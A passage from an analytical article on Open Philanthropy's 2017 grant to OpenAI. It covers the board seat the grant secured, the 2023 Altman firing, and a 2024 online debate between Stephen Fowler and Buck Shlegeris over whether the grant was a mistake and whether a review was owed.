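The connection with the grant is looser than this suggests. Karnofsky has said that the grant got Open Philanthropy a seat "for a few years". He left the board in 2021 because his wife was helping to start Anthropic. Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined that year, and some have speculated that Karnofsky recommended her as his successor. The board also did not accuse Altman of neglecting safety, so its defeat was not necessarily a defeat for safety.

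On 18 November, while Altman was out, an effective altruist taking part in an online discussion of the grant wrote that it still seemed like a good bet. But they worried that Altman and Brockman might start a new lab that cared less about safety, or return and remove the safety-focused directors. The second happened three days later. The participant thought that acquiring influence could have been right even if the people who held it later made a bad tactical mistake.

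Others thought the mistake came earlier. One commenter thought $30 million was not a bad price for a seat on the board of what became the leading lab, but was surprised that those involved had made so little effort to keep it. In their view, about half the board cared about AI safety at the start of 2023, and none of it did a year later. They also wondered whether one or two seats could have been enough against a chief executive who could take the whole company elsewhere.

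That last doubt makes it hard to argue both that the grant did little to speed up AI and that it bought a valuable board seat. The easier it was for OpenAI's people to find another backer, the less the grant can have sped up AI. But if they could easily find another backer, the seat was also less valuable, because a director's power depends on the company being unable to leave. A defender can say that the money was replaceable in 2017 and that the seat was still powerful then, since OpenAI's staff could not yet have walked out together. This is possible, but it requires a rather specific situation in which OpenAI had plenty of other donors and its staff had nowhere else to go as a group.

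### Whether the grant was plainly bad in advance

In 2024 Stephen Fowler said online that nobody involved in recommending the OpenAI grant should have any part in AI safety decisions again, and named Karnofsky and Christiano in particular. Fowler argued that OpenAI was clearly not giving safety enough weight, and that this had been the default outcome because people and companies rarely turn down huge profits and power. Fowler added that decision-makers who suffer nothing for terrible decisions have no stake in getting them right.

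The most popular reply came from Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. He quoted the 2017 page to show that Open Philanthropy had made the grant mainly to gain a partnership with OpenAI and a role in its governance, not to speed OpenAI up. On this view, the grant was not necessarily a mistake even if OpenAI was bad, since a funder might reasonably pay for influence over a bad organisation. Someone else replied that the page had also called general support beneficial in itself.

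Fowler accepted that speed had not been the purpose but raised other objections to the grant. Fowler argued that it had done little to improve governance, as the board's failure to remove Altman showed, and that it had made OpenAI appear more concerned about safety than it was and led people to work there. The money might also have brought advanced AI closer. Fowler cited Wikipedia's figure that OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, a quarter of its expenses. Total spending that year was therefore about $32 million, so Open Philanthropy's $10 million instalment could have covered nearly a third of it.

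The money could also have gone elsewhere. By Fowler's rough estimate, $30 million could have funded an organisation the size of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for about ten years at its 2017 budget, or about four at its 2020 budget. The replacement argument strengthens this objection. If other donors would have given OpenAI the same $30 million, then Open Philanthropy's grant did not increase OpenAI's funding, and the partnership alone had to be worth more than several years of another organisation's work.

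Shlegeris thought Fowler had not come close to showing that the grant was obviously bad when Open Philanthropy made it in 2017, because the plan had a reasonable chance of working as late as November 2023. When the board fired Altman that month, prediction market bettors thought it plausible that he would stay out. If he had, Fowler would presumably not have called the effect on governance underwhelming.

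Fowler moved slightly towards this view but was not convinced, because Open Philanthropy had known OpenAI much better than the average person betting on a forecasting site. Another problem with the reply is that the markets estimated only the chance that the firing would last once it had happened. In 2017 Open Philanthropy also had to consider whether sympathetic people would still be on the board years later and whether they would ever act. If those chances were 50% and 20%, and a firing had a 40% chance of lasting, the plan had a 4% chance of removing a chief executive. That is low, but Open Philanthropy had said it was betting on a small chance of a very large effect, and a director can be useful without firing anyone.

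Several participants argued about whether anyone had seen the problem coming. One said the best evidence that the outcome had been the default would be people saying so at the time. Another answered that they had opposed seeking influence inside labs since 2018, and had predicted that the strategy would fail because of the labs' incentives and would create conflicts of interest. Within weeks of the grant, Hoffman had warned about a race and about the value of Open Philanthropy's endorsement. These early objections from informed people count against treating the outcome as simple bad luck. But objections from a few people don't make a decision plainly wrong, especially as Hoffman thought in 2017 that the labs were probably not on a path to superintelligence.

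Fowler's proposed punishment drew more criticism than the complaint behind it. The objection was that if leaders have to resign whenever a large bet fails, they will avoid large bets, and nobody will notice the good opportunities they pass up. One participant suggested judging leaders by how they had treated critics at the time. On this view, a leader who admitted that a decision was difficult and turned out to be wrong deserves more patience than one who used their influence to silence the opposition.

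### The missing review

Some participants wanted an investigation more than punishment. One recommended a review like those engineers hold after a serious failure, which look for causes without blaming anyone so that the people involved will cooperate. Another objected that this works inside a company, where staff answer to whoever runs the review, and asked who Karnofsky and Christiano were accountable to.

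Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, still does not seem to have published the thorough review it planned in 2017, and the people arguing in 2024 had none to cite. They worked from the 2017 page, from what had happened at OpenAI since, and from scraps such as Karnofsky's remark in 2022 that he did not know whether OpenAI made people sign agreements not to criticise it. (A critic thought that a former director with his contacts could have found out.)

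As one commenter said, judging the grant requires knowing what Karnofsky did on the board and what OpenAI would have done if he had not joined. A few people remember or have records of what he did, but they may not be free to share them.
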